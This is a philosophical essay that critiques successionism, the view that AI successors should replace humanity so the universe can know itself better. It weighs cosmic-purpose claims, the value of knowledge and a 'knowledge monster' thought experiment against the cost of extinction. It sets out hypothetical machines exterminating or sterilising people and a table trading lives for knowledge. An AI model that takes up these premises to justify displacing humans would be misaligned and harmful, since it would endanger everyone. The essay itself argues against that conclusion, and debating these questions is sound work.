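The word "successor" can have a broad meaning in Faggella's interview series, *The Trajectory*. The title of the episode with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the successor as a wiser, AI-assisted civilisation, which could still be full of people.

Committed successionists seem to be few. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality and a critic of Silicon Valley, told the Wall Street Journal as much, but added that they hold very influential positions.

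### What is the successor supposed to be better at?

Of these people, only Lovelock put knowledge first, and he was making a forecast. Tsiolkovsky cared most about happiness. Sutton talks mainly about intelligence, Verdon about growth and the spread of intelligence and consciousness, and Faggella about moral value and power. A supporter of the self-knowledge argument can't count them all as allies, because their standards would favor different machines.

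One hypothetical machine, a network of telescopes and computers, maps every galaxy and predicts every supernova but feels nothing. Another feels constant delight but learns nothing after its first minute. Someone who values knowledge will prefer the network, unless she thinks knowing requires consciousness, while someone who values happy experience will prefer the delighted machine. Someone who values intelligence, and defines it only as skill at reaching goals, might prefer a machine that excels at managing online casinos to either of them.

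An appeal to consciousness also makes replacement a bad gamble, because we know that people are conscious but not whether machines would be. The astrobiologist David Grinspoon told Powell that predictions like Lovelock's depend on open questions, since "we don't know how brains work or what consciousness is". Killing everyone to make room for machines might replace billions of conscious people with machines that experience nothing.

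The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports Sutton's suggestion that some AIs might be more like citizens than tools, and that it would be unethical to treat powerful ones as slaves. If he is right, their moral worth would be a reason for them to share the Earth with humans, as citizens share a country, but not for them to inherit it through human extinction. A newborn baby has as much moral worth as anyone, but that doesn't mean her grandparents must die so that she can have their home.

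A successionist may reply that machines will matter *more* than we do. But if they matter more because they have more of something humans also have, then humans matter too, and the best outcome seems to include both.

*Why I am not a successionist* questions whether such machines would be our heirs. It describes imaginary chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat. The llamas gradually become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees, and take over the planet. The llamas are not the chimpanzees' descendants, whereas humans did descend from ancient apes. Lovelock and Sutton both call machines our offspring, and Sutton adds that we can choose whether to see them that way. But if this is only a choice of description, it makes no difference to the people who would be sterilised. *Why I am not a successionist* does allow that building a worthy successor would be worthwhile if human extinction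 were nearly inevitable. Like an archive on the Moon, the machines would then be worth leaving behind, but they would not be a reason for us to go extinct.

### Does a forest matter if nobody knows it?

The question so far has been whether people should give way to machines, but converting the biosphere would also destroy millions of species that have never tried to understand the universe. If only knowers and what they know have value, a successor could justifiably destroy the Amazon rainforest once it had finished studying it.

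The philosopher Richard Routley (1935–96), who later took the name Richard Sylvan, devised a famous thought experiment against views of this kind. In his 1973 paper *Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?*, he imagined the last man alive after a worldwide collapse. Before he dies, the man painlessly destroys every animal and plant he can. No human being will ever miss them. Routley was arguing against the principle that people may do as they like so long as they don't harm other people or irreparably harm themselves, which implies that the last man does nothing wrong. Routley thought the man's actions were obviously wrong, and concluded that Western ethics had left something out.

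The case is directly relevant to the self-knowledge argument because nobody will be left to know the forest after the man dies. If it would still be better for the forest to stand, then the forest's value doesn't depend on anyone knowing it.

One objection to that conclusion is that our reaction to the case is really about the man. In *Ideals of Human Excellence and Preserving Natural Environments* (1983), Thomas Hill argued that we may object to the destruction of nature because of the kind of person who would do it. He described a man who tore out a lovely garden, with an old avocado tree, and covered it in asphalt. The man may have violated nobody's rights, but he seems to lack humility. Likewise, the last man may be vicious even if the forest has no value of its own. We can remove him from the case by supposing that, after the last person has died, an asteroid either sterilises the Earth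 or narrowly misses it. Many people will still hope that it misses, but some of them may be thinking of the animals, who can enjoy their lives. The purest test would therefore be a planet of mosses and ferns on which no animal will ever evolve, and there the intuition is much weaker.

G. E. Moore changed his mind about whether anything can be good without consciousness, which shows how hard the question is to settle. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he compared a beautiful world with a heap of filth, neither of which anyone would ever see, and thought it better that the beautiful one exist. By 1912 he had decided that nothing is good in itself unless it includes some consciousness.

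A defender of the self-knowledge argument can't dismiss the ferns by saying that their survival benefits nobody, because her own argument relies on impersonal value. Having accepted one such value, she needs a reason to exclude living nature. She might adopt the later Moore's requirement, but then the knowledge of an unconscious successor would have no value in itself either.

Routley's case doesn't show that nature outweighs everything else, because his last man destroys for no good purpose, whereas a machine successor would be doing science. Routley also thought it would be wrong for a whole last generation of people to clear the forests, farm all the land and kill off the wild animals to meet their own needs or simply to keep busy. Still, a deep understanding of the universe is a better reason than keeping busy, so it matters how much understanding would be gained by sacrificing the biosphere.

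Machines that could work in space would gain almost nothing by taking over the Earth. Living things make up less than a billionth of the planet's mass, so they are hardly worth collecting as raw material. Their land and sunlight would be more useful, but the whole Earth catches only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. A machine with no interest in forests might still take even that tiny gain, but anyone who asked machines to leave the Earth alone would be asking for very little.

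If Lovelock was right, machines would at first need the biosphere to keep them cool, and much later they would have the rest of the solar system. The harder case is the stage in between, when they might be able to manage without forests but not yet expand into space. Every hectare of trees would then reduce their computing power. If sparing the forests delayed their research by a thousand years, the delay would take up only a millionth of the roughly billion years that Lovelock expected the Novacene to last, whereas the loss of the forests would be permanent.

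Machines could even benefit the biosphere. Without help, organic life has perhaps another billion years before the Sun makes the Earth too hot for it. Large enough mirrors, placed in space rather than on forested land, would cool the forests as well as the machines, and some species might then survive longer than they otherwise would.

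## If the universe has a direction, are we obliged to follow it?

Lovelock, Sutton and Verdon all present machine minds as the latest stage of something that began long before there were people. Even if they are right, and the universe has been moving toward knowing itself, first through brains and now through computers, we need a further premise to conclude that we should help it along, or at least get out of its way. It is hard to find a premise that is both true and useful to the self-knowledge argument.

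### From "is" to "ought"

In 1740 the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality keep moving from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be, without explaining the step. In one of his examples, an oak drops an acorn, which grows into a sapling that eventually overtops the oak and kills it. The sapling is related to the oak much as a murderer is to the parent he kills, since each destroys what brought it into existence. Nobody blames the sapling, so that relation can't be what makes the murder wrong.

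Lovelock and Sutton describe machines as our offspring. Even if that description is accurate, it doesn't settle whether the machines would do wrong by killing us, or whether we would do wrong by letting them. One can accept this without accepting Hume's conclusion that moral judgements come from feeling and not from reason.

The simplest premise that would fill the gap is that people should promote whatever the universe tends toward. But the best-established tendency in physics is toward disorder, and it probably ends in heat death. According to the thermodynamics behind Verdon's movement, living things hasten this disorder. The Italian futurist Giulio Prisco (2024) illustrates the idea in *Q/A on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and effective accelerationism (e/acc)* with a room that would get untidy slowly if left alone, so the universe puts a messy teenager in it to speed things up. Someone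 could accept all of this physics and still think the teenager should tidy his room.

Alternatively, the defender could add the premise that knowledge is good. That would give people a reason to promote knowledge, but they would have the same reason if the universe were tending toward ignorance. The universe's direction would matter only for working out how much knowledge is achievable and how to get it.

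In "Naturalistic Ethics", a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore examined an attempt to derive a duty from a direction. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer had argued that human conduct becomes more evolved as people fight less and cooperate more, and that it "gains ethical sanction" as it does so. Moore pointed out that Spencer had given arguments only for the claim about evolution and none for the claim that more evolved conduct is better, apparently because he hadn't noticed that the two claims were separate.

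Moore called this mistake the naturalistic fallacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he believed that goodness is a simple property that nobody can analyse in non-moral terms. Many philosophers now reject that belief, but the objection to Spencer doesn't depend on it. It makes sense to ask whether more evolved behaviour is better, and Spencer needed to answer that question.

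Moore wasn't sure that Spencer had committed the naturalistic fallacy, because Spencer also wrote that life is good only if it brings more pleasure than pain. That makes pleasure the standard and evolution at most a guide to it. Moore saw no fallacy in claiming that evolution has in fact been an improvement. But he noted that this is already an ethical judgement, and that some changes may have been for the worse even if things have improved overall. Likewise, anyone who calls the passage from stars to brains to computers progress must already have a standard by which the later stages are better.

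The phrase "survival of the fittest" makes it easy to forget this. The biologist T. H. Huxley, Julian's grandfather, noted in his lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893) that "fittest" sounds like "best" but only means best suited to the conditions. He said that if the northern hemisphere froze again, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. Moore gave a grimmer example. His contemporaries supposed that "higher races" had outlived lower ones such as the North American Indians, and he added, "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us." Machines that replaced humanity by force would have shown only that they were fitter in this sense.

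Huxley went further than Moore and argued that morality often requires people to resist what he called the cosmic process. He granted that evolution may explain people's moral feelings, but added that it explains their cruelty as well, since the thief and the murderer "follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". In the struggle for existence, the strong tread down the weak, whereas a decent society restrains the strong and aims at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". A hospital that keeps premature babies alive, for example, saves children whom natural selection would have killed.

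In *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, a reply published the same year, the critic Leslie Stephen feared that humanity would lose a fight with the cosmos. Huxley himself expected life on Earth to decline eventually, though he thought people could improve their condition for longer than recorded history has lasted. But even if humanity were certain to lose, nobody would have a duty to help bring that about.

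### Does history point toward minds?

The claim that the universe has a direction needs testing too. Any history that observers trace back from themselves will lead to observers, however rare they are, so the sequence from the Big Bang to stars, planets, cells and brains could look like progress toward minds even if the universe had no direction. Similarly, someone who studied only your direct ancestors might conclude that nobody ever dies childless, because everyone on the list had at least one child.

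A fair test of whether evolution has a direction would look at lines of descent other than our own. Most living things on Earth are still single-celled, and some animals have become simpler. Huxley mentioned *Lernaea*, a limbless, worm-like parasite from a group of many-limbed animals. Eyes have evolved dozens of times, but humans are the only living species that does astronomy. But crows, apes and octopuses evolved intelligence separately, so it must often be useful.

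The most complex organisms today are more complex than any that lived three billion years ago, but this doesn't require a drive toward complexity. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that life began about as simple as life can be, so it had room to vary only toward greater complexity. Even if each species were as likely to become simpler as more complex, a few would become much more complex than the first organisms. Evidence from other planets would help, but astronomers haven't yet confirmed life on any.

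Even if there has been a real trend so far, it need not continue. Moore called evolution, in the sense of development from lower to higher, a "temporary historical process" that depends on favourable conditions. He contrasted it with gravity, a law that doesn't stop when the climate changes. Under different conditions, the same laws of natural selection would produce decline and could even lead to human extinction.

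The futurist John Smart, writing on the website Centauri Dreams, makes a bolder case for a trend. He compares the universe to an embryo, which reliably develops into an adult despite countless accidents. He suspects that universes reproduce, and that selection among them has made the growth of intelligence just as predictable. But biologists know that embryos follow a plan because they have watched many of them grow, whereas astronomers have seen only one universe, and only part of its history. Smart admits that there is little science to prove or disprove his beliefs. He also expects advanced minds to become more ethical and empathic as they develop, which would presumably make them especially unlikely to want humanity dead.

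The strongest evidence for a direction may come from physics. In *Purposeful universe*, an essay summarising his book *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023), Goff argues that several constants of nature had to fall within a tiny range for life to be possible. If the cosmological constant had been somewhat larger, matter would have flown apart before any stars formed. He puts the chance of getting all the right values by luck at less than one in 10¹³⁶, and infers that something at the basis of reality is directed toward life.

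An obvious objection is that nobody could have observed a universe without life, so we shouldn't be surprised to find ourselves in one that permits it. Goff answers with a thought experiment from the philosopher John Leslie. Five expert marksmen fire at you repeatedly from close range for more than an hour and miss every time. You couldn't have noticed anything if they had hit you, but you would still want to know why they missed.

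Others explain the constants by supposing that there are many universes with different constants, so that some were bound to permit life. Goff compares them to a man who walks into a casino, sees a woman winning repeatedly at roulette, and concludes that the casino must be full. A large crowd makes it more likely that somebody is winning, but not that this woman is. Goff's opponents reply that the man could have seen her lose, whereas nobody could have seen a lifeless universe. Goff responds by adding a sniper who would have shot the man on entry unless he saw a winner, and says the man's inference is still bad.

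Philosophers still disagree about this. The comparison with the marksmen also has a weakness, because people know roughly how often marksmen hit their targets, but nobody knows what other values the constants could have had or how likely each was. Even if Goff is right, his argument shows a direction toward life in general and gives no sign that this direction favors scientific instruments over people.

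### Nagel, Goff and Mulgan

A defender might still try to argue that the universe's direction is itself toward what is good. According to Lott (2014) in *Explaining Value*, Nagel believes that there are real facts about what is good, and that Darwin's theory can't explain how creatures able to recognise them came to exist. Nagel suggests that nature tends toward value, and that this tendency helps to explain why living things appeared and evolved. If he is right, helping the universe move in that direction means helping to bring about something good.

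But Nagel can close the gap only because he includes value in his description of the tendency. People therefore have to judge whether an event is good before they can tell whether it is part of the tendency. Suppose machines are about to exterminate humanity. A follower of Nagel can't conclude that this is good just because it is about to happen, since a tendency toward value can still allow bad events. She has to ask whether the extermination would be good, and she could ask that without any theory of the cosmos.

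Nagel's theory doesn't put knowledge above people either. The value he has in mind is inseparable from life and consciousness, and each human life is part of the awakening he describes. Nagel is also an atheist, so his theory includes no creator whose plans people would frustrate by surviving.

Goff's conscious universe has goals that we could respect or ignore, but he infers those goals from the value of life, not the other way round. People suspect cheating when the partner of a lottery's boss wins the jackpot, but not when a stranger does. Goff thinks the physical constants deserve the same suspicion because they allowed something valuable, a universe with plants, animals and "people who can fall in love". So anyone who accepts his argument has already accepted that people are valuable, and can't use the purpose it establishes to show that they are dispensable.

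Goff also holds that every individual has rights that nobody, however powerful or intelligent, may infringe. He imagines a doctor who could save five patients by killing a healthy one for his organs, and says the doctor has no right to do so without the patient's consent. Goff uses the case to argue that even God would have no right to allow terrible suffering for a greater good. On the same principle, neither a conscious universe nor machines acting on its behalf would have the right to kill people to help the universe understand itself better.

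Goff does claim that a cosmic purpose could make our lives more meaningful, because contributing to it would be about as big a difference as anyone could make. But he thinks human life can be very meaningful without one, through kindness, creativity and the search for knowledge. He contrasts himself with the philosopher David Benatar, who, in Goff's account, thinks life without a cosmic purpose is so meaningless that people should stop having children and let humanity die out. Oddly, people can reach the conclusion that humanity should die out whether they deny or insist that the universe has a purpose.

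Charles Repp doubts even the modest claim about meaning. In *Would our lives be more meaningful if the universe had a purpose* (2024), published on the Blog of the APA, he compares a cosmic purpose to an election campaign. A campaign is more likely to succeed as more people join it, but each person's vote still counts only once. Repp also thinks Goff never explains why we should adopt the universe's goals as our own.

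Repp suggests a better explanation, drawn from the philosopher Robert Nozick, that life gains meaning by connecting us to things beyond ourselves, such as family, justice or truth. We can ask what any such thing is for, unless it is so large that nothing lies outside it. A universe with a purpose for humanity might be that large. Even if this is right, someone has to be alive to have the connection, so it is a poor reason for humanity to die out.

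Tim Mulgan's *Purpose in the Universe* (2015) looks more dangerous because it defends "ananthropocentric purposivism", the view that the universe has a purpose but humans are irrelevant to it. Mulgan borrows religious believers' arguments to show that something explains why the universe exists and is friendly to life. He then borrows atheists' arguments, such as the amount of suffering in the world and our small place in it, to show that whatever this something is, it doesn't care about us. In an interview with Five Books, Goff says that on this view we are an accidental by-product on the way to a greater form of intelligence.

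That sounds like an invitation to step aside, but Mulgan draws different lessons. Mulgan, in *What If God Is Just Not That Into You?*, a short summary of the book, lists three ways in which his view would change a believer's life:

- She would have an extra reason to study the universe, for example through cosmology or evolutionary biology.
- She could admire or imitate a God who took no interest in her.
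- If she learned something about the cosmic values, she could give more weight to activities that reflect them, such as complex creative work, and less to frivolous pleasures.

The third change comes closest to supporting the self-knowledge argument. If the cosmic values favoured knowledge, knowledge would count for more against other goods. But Mulgan is discussing how to rank projects within a human life, and nothing on his list involves giving up that life. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Purpose in the Universe*, he devotes a chapter to answering the charge that his view leaves no room for human well-being. Forrest's *Review of 'Purpose in the Universe'* adds that Mulgan's own ethics is utilitarian and gives great weight to suffering. If an extinction caused a lot of suffering, that would therefore count heavily against it.

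If humans are irrelevant to the cosmic purpose, their deaths don't advance it. The defender would have to show that we are in the way, a separate claim that premise 4 addresses. Successors might also be no more relevant than we are. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that if limited abilities make humans irrelevant, the same argument applies to any finite mind, because a more capable one is always possible. The reviewer intends this as a criticism of Mulgan, but it should also worry anyone who expects our replacements to be more relevant. Mulgan himself warns against "self-aggrandizing" beliefs, and the belief that humanity exists to create a cosmic intelligence could well be one.

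### Is our will part of the universe's will?

Prisco supports Verdon's movement, effective accelerationism, and agrees that people should develop powerful AI at full speed, because this reflects what he calls "the will of the universe". But he disagrees with the philosopher Nick Land, one of the movement's inspirations, who in Prisco's account saw history as a machine indifferent to human hopes and suffering. Prisco objects that we belong to the universe too and "our will is part of the will of the universe", so the universe can't be completely indifferent to us.

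A defender of extinction who relies on the weak reading of cosmic self-knowledge faces a good objection. If an astronomer's knowledge of the stars is the universe's knowledge, then her wish to go on living is the universe's wish, and the defender has to take both into account.

But parts of a whole can conflict. A fox wants to eat a rabbit, and the rabbit wants to get away. Both wants belong to the universe, but that doesn't protect the rabbit. In a note to his lecture, Huxley conceded that morality is part of the cosmic process it opposes, and compared it to the governor of a steam engine, a part that stops the engine from running too fast. The American philosopher John Dewey took up the point in an 1898 essay, also called *Evolution and Ethics*, arguing that when people seem to be fighting nature, they are using one part of it to change another, as a gardener does with soil and water.

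Prisco's objection doesn't prove that human wishes must prevail, and he doesn't think they must. He puts what he calls our cosmic duty first and wants the movement to have a human face only "as far as possible". He agrees with Lovelock that digital life will replace us, but he hopes it will take us along by including copies of human minds.

The reply weakens the appeal to cosmic will even further. If the universe contains both the wish to build our replacements and the wish to survive, there is no single will to obey, and someone has to explain why only the first wish represents the universe. If the reason is that the machines will probably win, the argument is only that they can kill us more easily than we can kill them. If the reason is that their victory would be better, people should debate that claim without appealing to the universe's will.

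People also find their own preferences in the universe suspiciously easily. In *Cosmic Fichteanism vs Cosmic Sadism*, Moynihan traces the idea that nature wants our extinction to the Marquis de Sade in 1795, almost as soon as people were able to think about human extinction. Smart, by contrast, thinks nature is making minds kinder.

A cosmopsychist could answer Prisco's objection by saying that the cosmic mind has a will separate from ours. Such a mind might care no more about our wishes than a person cares about a skin cell. But it would still be unclear why we should do what this mind wants.

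### A creator who wants to eat us

In *The Absurd* (1971), Nagel imagines learning that humans were bred as meat for other creatures. He thinks this wouldn't give our lives meaning, because we wouldn't know why those creatures' lives mattered, and even if our role as food made us meaningful to them, it might mean nothing to us. He observes that people who serve God hope to share in his glory, whereas a chicken doesn't share in the glory of the dish it becomes. Repp uses a similar case, in which our cosmic purpose is to feed a more rational species that will succeed us.

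Both philosophers are discussing meaning, but the case is even clearer for duty. Suppose a creator made human beings in order to eat them, and proved it by showing us her original designs. We would have a purpose, just as a kitchen knife does. Yet a woman who escaped and a neighbour who hid her would have done nothing wrong.

We don't have to serve the creator's purpose just because she gave us life. Parents also bring people into existence, sometimes for a purpose, such as having someone to run the farm. Their daughter may owe them gratitude if they treat her well, but she doesn't have to run the farm, and she certainly doesn't have to let them kill her. A religious reader may object that God's commands do create duties. But most believers who say so also hold that God is good, and this creator has given us little reason to think that she is.

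Now suppose that the creator learns something new about the universe from each person she eats, and records it for ever. Some people may feel that this gives us some reason to accept being eaten. If it does, that reason doesn't depend on her having made us, because her discoveries would be worth exactly as much if we had evolved by accident on another planet and she had found us there.

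## Is knowledge good enough to outweigh the loss of humanity?

The creator's discoveries can give someone a reason to accept being eaten only if knowledge is good, so we need to ask how good it is. The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971) gave perhaps the best short argument that knowledge is good for its own sake. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he asked readers to compare two states of the universe in which people are equally virtuous and equally happy, and happiness goes to the virtuous to the same extent. The only difference is that people in one state understand the nature and laws of the universe far better. Ross thought nobody could doubt that the state with more understanding is better.

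Ross compares two universes whose people are equally good and happy, but the people in one understand more. Because happiness is the same in both, the extra understanding can't be better merely because it led to vaccines or warmer houses. It is also the kind of knowledge that a defender of the self-knowledge argument cares about. But since both universes contain people, the comparison shows only that understanding adds something, not what else we should give up to get it, so it doesn't justify giving up humanity.

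Ross's ranking of knowledge against other goods doesn't help the defender. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he ranked virtue "infinitely" above knowledge, so no amount of knowledge could make up for the loss of any virtue. Human extinction would end all human kindness and courage. Successors might be virtuous too, but on Ross's ranking their kindness would matter far more than their knowledge.

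Ross's ranking is too strict. He also put virtue infinitely above pleasure, and critics reply that a world of great pain would then be better than a world of great pleasure if the happier one contained a single extra minor sin. The Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, doubts all such claims, because whatever makes something good at all seems to make it good enough to outweigh other goods sometimes. So the defender can reject Ross's ranking, but then she cannot consistently put knowledge infinitely above human lives.

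According to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross thought a piece of knowledge was better than a pleasure only if it at least partly satisfied a desire to know, which he counted as a virtue. On his view, if a machine recorded the history of every star without ever wanting to know it, its knowledge would be of no higher kind than pleasure.

Hurka values knowledge more highly. He is a perfectionist, so he thinks certain excellences make a life better whether or not anyone wants or enjoys them. In a lecture, Hurka (2024) discussed two of these, knowledge and achievement. *Value Theory* gives the example of Sigmund Freud, who refused painkillers at the end of his life so that he could think clearly. If only pleasure counted, his choice would have been a mistake.

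On this view, the most valuable knowledge applies across many places, times and things, and explains many other things we know. The law of gravity, which explains tides and orbits as well as falling apples, is worth far more than the number of blades of grass on a lawn. This suits the self-knowledge argument, since few subjects are more general than the universe. But it also means a successor couldn't add much by counting the craters on every moon. Humans have already found some very general laws, and nobody knows how many more there are to find. Details still have some value, though, because a law is worth more when we know more of what it explains.

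Hurka also doubts Aristotle and Aquinas's view that knowledge is a greater good than practical achievement, because the two have so much in common. In knowledge the mind matches the world, and in achievement the world comes to match a goal in someone's mind. He adds that loving relationships include thorough knowledge of another person's character. When a widow dies, some of what she knew about her husband may vanish from the universe, and human extinction would cause that kind of loss with each of eight billion deaths.

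The self-knowledge argument goes beyond Ross's comparison. Its defender has to treat the value of knowledge as impersonal, add it up across knowers without limit, and accept the total in exchange for human lives.

### Good for whom?

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard holds that whatever is good must be good for someone. If she is right, the new knowledge would have to be good for the successors, since it can't benefit the dead.

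But it isn't clear that we have a reason to create beings so that knowledge can be good for them. In an abstract posted by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton raises a similar objection to the idea that humanity should survive to keep rational activity going. He says we have reason "to make people rational, not to make rational people". Likewise, teaching a girl astronomy is good for her, but we don't let anyone down by not creating an astronomer. Replacing humanity would create new knowers while eliminating the people we could have taught.

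Hurka rejects the restriction this objection relies on. He thinks we can do without "good for" as a separate kind of value. Moore had already argued that when I call something "my own good", I can only mean that it is simply good and that I have it.

Ross's comparison doesn't settle this dispute. If the same people live in both universes, the one with more understanding is also better *for them*, so Korsgaard can explain why we prefer it. Suppose instead that the two universes contain different people, equal in number, virtue and happiness. No one is better off in one universe than in the other, because no one exists in both. Many people will still think the universe with more understanding is better, which is some evidence for impersonal value.

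The defender may therefore be entitled to claim that knowledge has impersonal value, meaning that it can make the world better without making it better for anyone in particular. But if knowledge can have this kind of value, so can humanity, and losing humanity can make the world worse in the same way.

### Adding up what everyone knows

Hurka describes several ways to combine the value in many lives into a total, and finds problems with all of them. The simplest is addition. But if understanding one small fact about a pebble has even a tiny value, then a large enough number of creatures that each understand only one such fact would be better than all of human science. Hurka notes that philosophers call conclusions like this "repugnant".

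Averaging avoids this result, since the average knowledge of the creatures by the pebbles is very low. It might even seem to favour extinction, because removing humans would raise the average in a universe that also contained brilliant machines. Hurka points out that some versions of the averaging view make it best to kill every member of a population who falls below the average. Once the humans had gone, though, some machines would be below the new average. Killing them would raise the average again and put more machines below it, so the killing would stop only when all the survivors knew equally much, possibly leaving a single machine.

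It is also unclear how to count knowledge that many minds share. If a million machines learning the same theorem is a million times as good as one machine learning it, then the quickest way to improve the universe is to run endless copies of a mind that already knows physics, even though the copies would discover nothing. We could instead count each truth only once, however many minds know it. That seems closer to what people mean by the universe knowing itself, but then additional minds add no value unless they learn something new.

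Moore thought, as Hurka explains, that parts may be worth more or less together than they would be apart, so we can't always find the value of a whole by adding up the values of its parts. He thought knowledge had little or no value alone but contributed enormously to larger wholes, such as affection for someone whose character one understands. If Moore was right, a thousandfold increase in knowledge could leave the universe worse if gaining it meant losing everything that knowledge had improved.

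His principle can also support the defender. Physicists have one theory for gravity and another for particles, and a single theory that explained both might be worth more than the two put together. The value of knowledge might then grow faster than its amount. So the principle means that nobody can assume the values of separate pieces of knowledge simply add up, but it doesn't prove that knowledge has diminishing returns.

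How someone gets the knowledge might also matter. Ross thought pleasure was good only if it was innocent, so on his view a torturer's enjoyment doesn't improve a world. *Rossian Totalism About Intrinsic Value* (Oliveira, 2016) builds partly on Ross's claims about pleasure to explain how we should work out the value of whole worlds. It seems a little too convenient to treat knowledge as Ross treats pleasure and say that facts learned by killing people add nothing. A true theory of dark energy is good to understand even if its discoverer was a murderer, though the murder was still wrong.

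### A thousandfold increase

Let K be the amount of knowledge in the universe, with present human knowledge equal to 1. Suppose successors would keep everything humans have learned and raise K to 1,000.

Suppose the amount of knowledge, K, rises from its present level of 1 to 1,000. On a linear scale, where the value of knowledge, V, equals K, the gain in value is 999. On a second scale, V = 10K/(K + 9), present knowledge also has a value of 1, but V levels off and never reaches 10 however large K becomes. V rises only to about 9.9, a gain of about 8.9. If successors then increased K another thousandfold, V would rise by a further 999,000 on the linear scale and by less than 0.1 on the second.

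To decide whether either gain is worth eight billion lives, we also need an exchange rate between knowledge and lives. The table shows three possible values for how many lives all present human knowledge is worth for its own sake. If it is worth 80 million lives, for example, the loss of eight billion people is 100 times the value of present knowledge.

| Present knowledge is worth | Loss of eight billion lives | Linear scale (gain of 999) | Scale that levels off (gain of 8.9) |
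|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million lives | 2,000 | Keep humanity | Keep humanity |
| 80 million lives | 100 | Replace humanity | Keep humanity |
| 1.6 billion lives | 5 | Replace humanity | Replace humanity |

On the linear scale, the gain from replacement exceeds the loss if present knowledge is worth more than about eight million lives. On the other scale, it must be worth more than about 900 million. Both thresholds are lower than they should be, which favors the defender, because they leave out people not yet born. If ten billion more people would have been born in the next century, including them would more than double the loss.

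The self-knowledge argument doesn't include a way to measure knowledge or to weigh it against other goods. Calling knowledge a greater good than life or pleasure doesn't solve this because, as Hurka points out, such comparisons can depend on an arbitrary choice of units. If one unit of knowledge is worth two units of pleasure, knowledge looks like the greater good. Making the unit of knowledge a quarter of the size reverses the ranking without changing the value of any actual knowledge or pleasure, because one unit of knowledge is then worth only half a unit of pleasure.

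The amount people spend on knowledge doesn't show how many deaths it would justify. Suppose a government spends ten billion dollars on a space telescope when a charity could save a life for five thousand. If the charity could keep saving lives at that price, the money would have saved two million people. The defender might conclude that society already trades an enormous number of lives for pictures of galaxies. But people also spend billions on perfume, and no one thinks this makes it acceptable to kill for perfume.

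A better test is a fire in an observatory, with time to carry out either an unconscious cleaner or the only recording of an exploding star, whose light will never pass the Earth again. Nearly everyone would save the cleaner. This suggests that it would take a great deal of knowledge to outweigh one life, though it doesn't show how many lives the whole of science is worth.

### The knowledge monster

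In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", which get far more happiness from each person they devour than that person loses. Anyone who wanted only to maximise total happiness would have to feed everybody to them.

We can also imagine a knowledge monster, which gains more understanding from any resource than anyone else could. If we give it a school's electricity, it discovers a new law of physics, whereas the pupils would only have learned long division. It then asks for the hospitals and the farms, and eventually for the atoms in our bodies. Total knowledge rises at every step, so on the linear scale we should keep feeding it whenever its gain outweighs the other losses. A machine that had replaced humanity because it knew more would have to make way for the monster for the same reason.

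A scale that levels off would limit the monster's value. Suppose the formula applies to each knower separately, with K = 1 for an ordinary person. A monster that knew a thousand times as much would then be worth only about ten people. A crowded planet of moderately curious people would have a very high total value, although a more crowded planet of equally curious machines would have a higher one.

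Some people will accept the monster's demands. They can say that we recoil only because we can't imagine what it understands. Derek Parfit made a similar reply to Nozick, arguing that nobody can really picture a life millions of times more worth living than ours. A laboratory mouse has no idea what scientists learn from it, yet many people approve of the experiment. Hurka describes Nietzsche's view that the value of a society depends mainly or entirely on its few most excellent members, and that everyone else should devote themselves to improving those few lives. A follower of Nietzsche might therefore willingly help the monster.

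This position is consistent, but the comparison with mice doesn't give it much support. People who approve of experiments on mice usually do so because they expect the experiments to help cure diseases, and they don't think a professor may experiment on a neighbour who left school at fourteen. The monster's supporters will answer that it surpasses us by far more than a professor surpasses her neighbour, but then they need to say how big the difference has to be before one being may consume another. If they just say that the monster's lead is big enough, they are assuming the exchange rate that the self-knowledge argument was missing.

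### What extinction would cost

If people alive today have an average of 40 years left, killing everyone would take away 320 billion years of life. Those people would also object, and whether anyone may overrule them is a question about rights and consent, not about how much value would be gained or lost.

A gentler plan would let everyone live to old age but prevent any more births. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler considers such a case in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), borrowing it from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Scheffler thinks many people would still lose heart, and much of what they do would come to seem pointless. A cancer researcher, for example, may not expect to find a cure herself, but she expects someone to be around to use it. Scheffler calls the survival of other people after our deaths the "collective afterlife", and argues that much of what we value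 depends on it.

Science also depends on future generations. An astronomer who begins a two-hundred-year survey of the sky relies on people born after her death to finish it. The defender can fairly reply that machines could finish the survey, and the astronomer might be delighted. But a baker who hopes to pass on the family recipe won't find much comfort in machines that have no use for food.

Cholbi thinks Scheffler is probably right that we have reason to hope for a collective afterlife, but doubts that this reason depends on Scheffler's particular outlook. If it doesn't, people with quite different values could share the hope, which would make the loss of humanity harder for a successionist to dismiss.

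These costs are personal, in that they come from what particular people love and are trying to do. Handfield argues that the strongest reasons for prolonging our species are all of this kind, and will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. Handfield also expects that impartial reasons will one day favour ending the species sooner, and that our descendants may then face a tragic conflict between the two kinds of reasons. But a conflict is tragic only if there are serious reasons on both sides, so even this view does not justify ignoring the attachments.

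Others find an impersonal loss too. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, distinguishes two explanations of why survival matters. One is that the future could contain a vast number of happy lives. The other, which Johann Frick defends, is that humanity already exists and is worth conserving. Frick thinks humanity has final value, as great works of art do, and that this gives us a reason to keep it going. On his view, we don't have to produce as many people as possible, just as someone who loves Vermeer doesn't have to fill the world with paintings.

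This matters to the proposed exchange because we don't value things worth conserving only for the amount of value they contain. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have some reason to keep a valuable thing even when we could replace it with something slightly better. If a town could melt down its medieval church bell and cast one with a purer tone, many residents would refuse, even knowing the new bell would sound better. Cohen didn't think this reason was absolute, so a large enough gain could still outweigh it. But the successor now has to be more than slightly better, and we again don't know how much better.

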